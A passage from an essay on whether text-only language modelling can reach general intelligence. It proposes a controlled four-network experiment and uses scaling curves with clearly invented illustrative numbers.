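A model that learned from text and then practised on written mathematics problems would meet the first condition but not the second. LeCun's claim in November 2026 and most of Riley's essay are about text, but LeCun's remark about "pure LLMs" was about search. People who disagree about step 6 can therefore be making compatible claims.

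The same model scored almost 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different setup, which shows how much the third condition can matter. Reinforcement learning and the checker that could reject a faulty step may have contributed a good deal to the Riemann proof. A defender of step 6 can always credit such successes to something other than language modelling.

Failures are just as ambiguous. The models in the block study had learned from images as well as text, so text-only training can't explain their trouble with falling towers. Their training data may have included too few pictures of unstable towers, or their design may make poor use of pictures.

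### A comparison that would isolate language modelling

Lupyan and colleagues suggest comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data as the direct test. To test step 6, researchers would need a few more versions, and could train four networks of the same size and design with the same amount of computing power.

- One would learn only from ordinary text.
- One would learn from the same text and from written versions of a large set of images and films, with the position, shape and colour of everything in them.
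- One would learn from the same text and from the images and films themselves.
- One would learn from the images and films without any language.

All four would first learn only by prediction, and the researchers would then give copies of each the same reinforcement learning. None would have tools. Invented scores show why the researchers would have to change one thing at a time.

| | Prediction only | With reinforcement learning |
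|---|---|---|
| Text | 40% | 65% |
| Text and images | 45% | 70% |

In this example, images add 5 points and reinforcement learning adds 25. A company that tested only its finished product would see only the final score of 70% and might credit the images.

The tests should include towers of blocks, routes through an unfamiliar building and new games, each presented in a form the network can process. The text-only network would get a tower as a list of the blocks' positions and sizes. Otherwise it would fail because it cannot see, which is already known.

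If the network with real images did much better than the one with ordinary text, text would be leaving out something important. If it also did much better than the one with written images, the format would matter as well as the information, and Chalmers's prediction would be wrong. If the network without language did as well as the others, Rothschild would be wrong.

The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment at several sizes, because step 6 says that language modelling *cannot* produce general intelligence, however large the model. Error rates often fall along a curve like

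$$E(C) = E_\infty + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $k$ and $\alpha$ set how much the error falls and how quickly, and $E_\infty$ is the error that remains however much is used. Here are two invented curves for a text-only network, both with $\alpha = 0.3$, on a test where people make 12% errors.

| Computing power | Error if the limit is 5% | Error if the limit is 20% |
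|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 25% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 20% |

The two curves are indistinguishable for the smallest network, but as networks get larger, only the first ever rises above human performance. Step 6 implies that text-only networks follow a curve like the second on at least some essential tests.

Such an experiment could refute step 6 by producing a single text-only network that met a reasonable definition of general intelligence. A curve that levelled off would be good evidence for step 6 but would not prove it, because a different design or better text might still lower the limit. The Pythia models come closest to the text-only condition, but they are far too small to show where the curve ends. A full-sized version would be expensive, and companies have little reason to pay for it because a model that can also use images is more useful to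 their customers.
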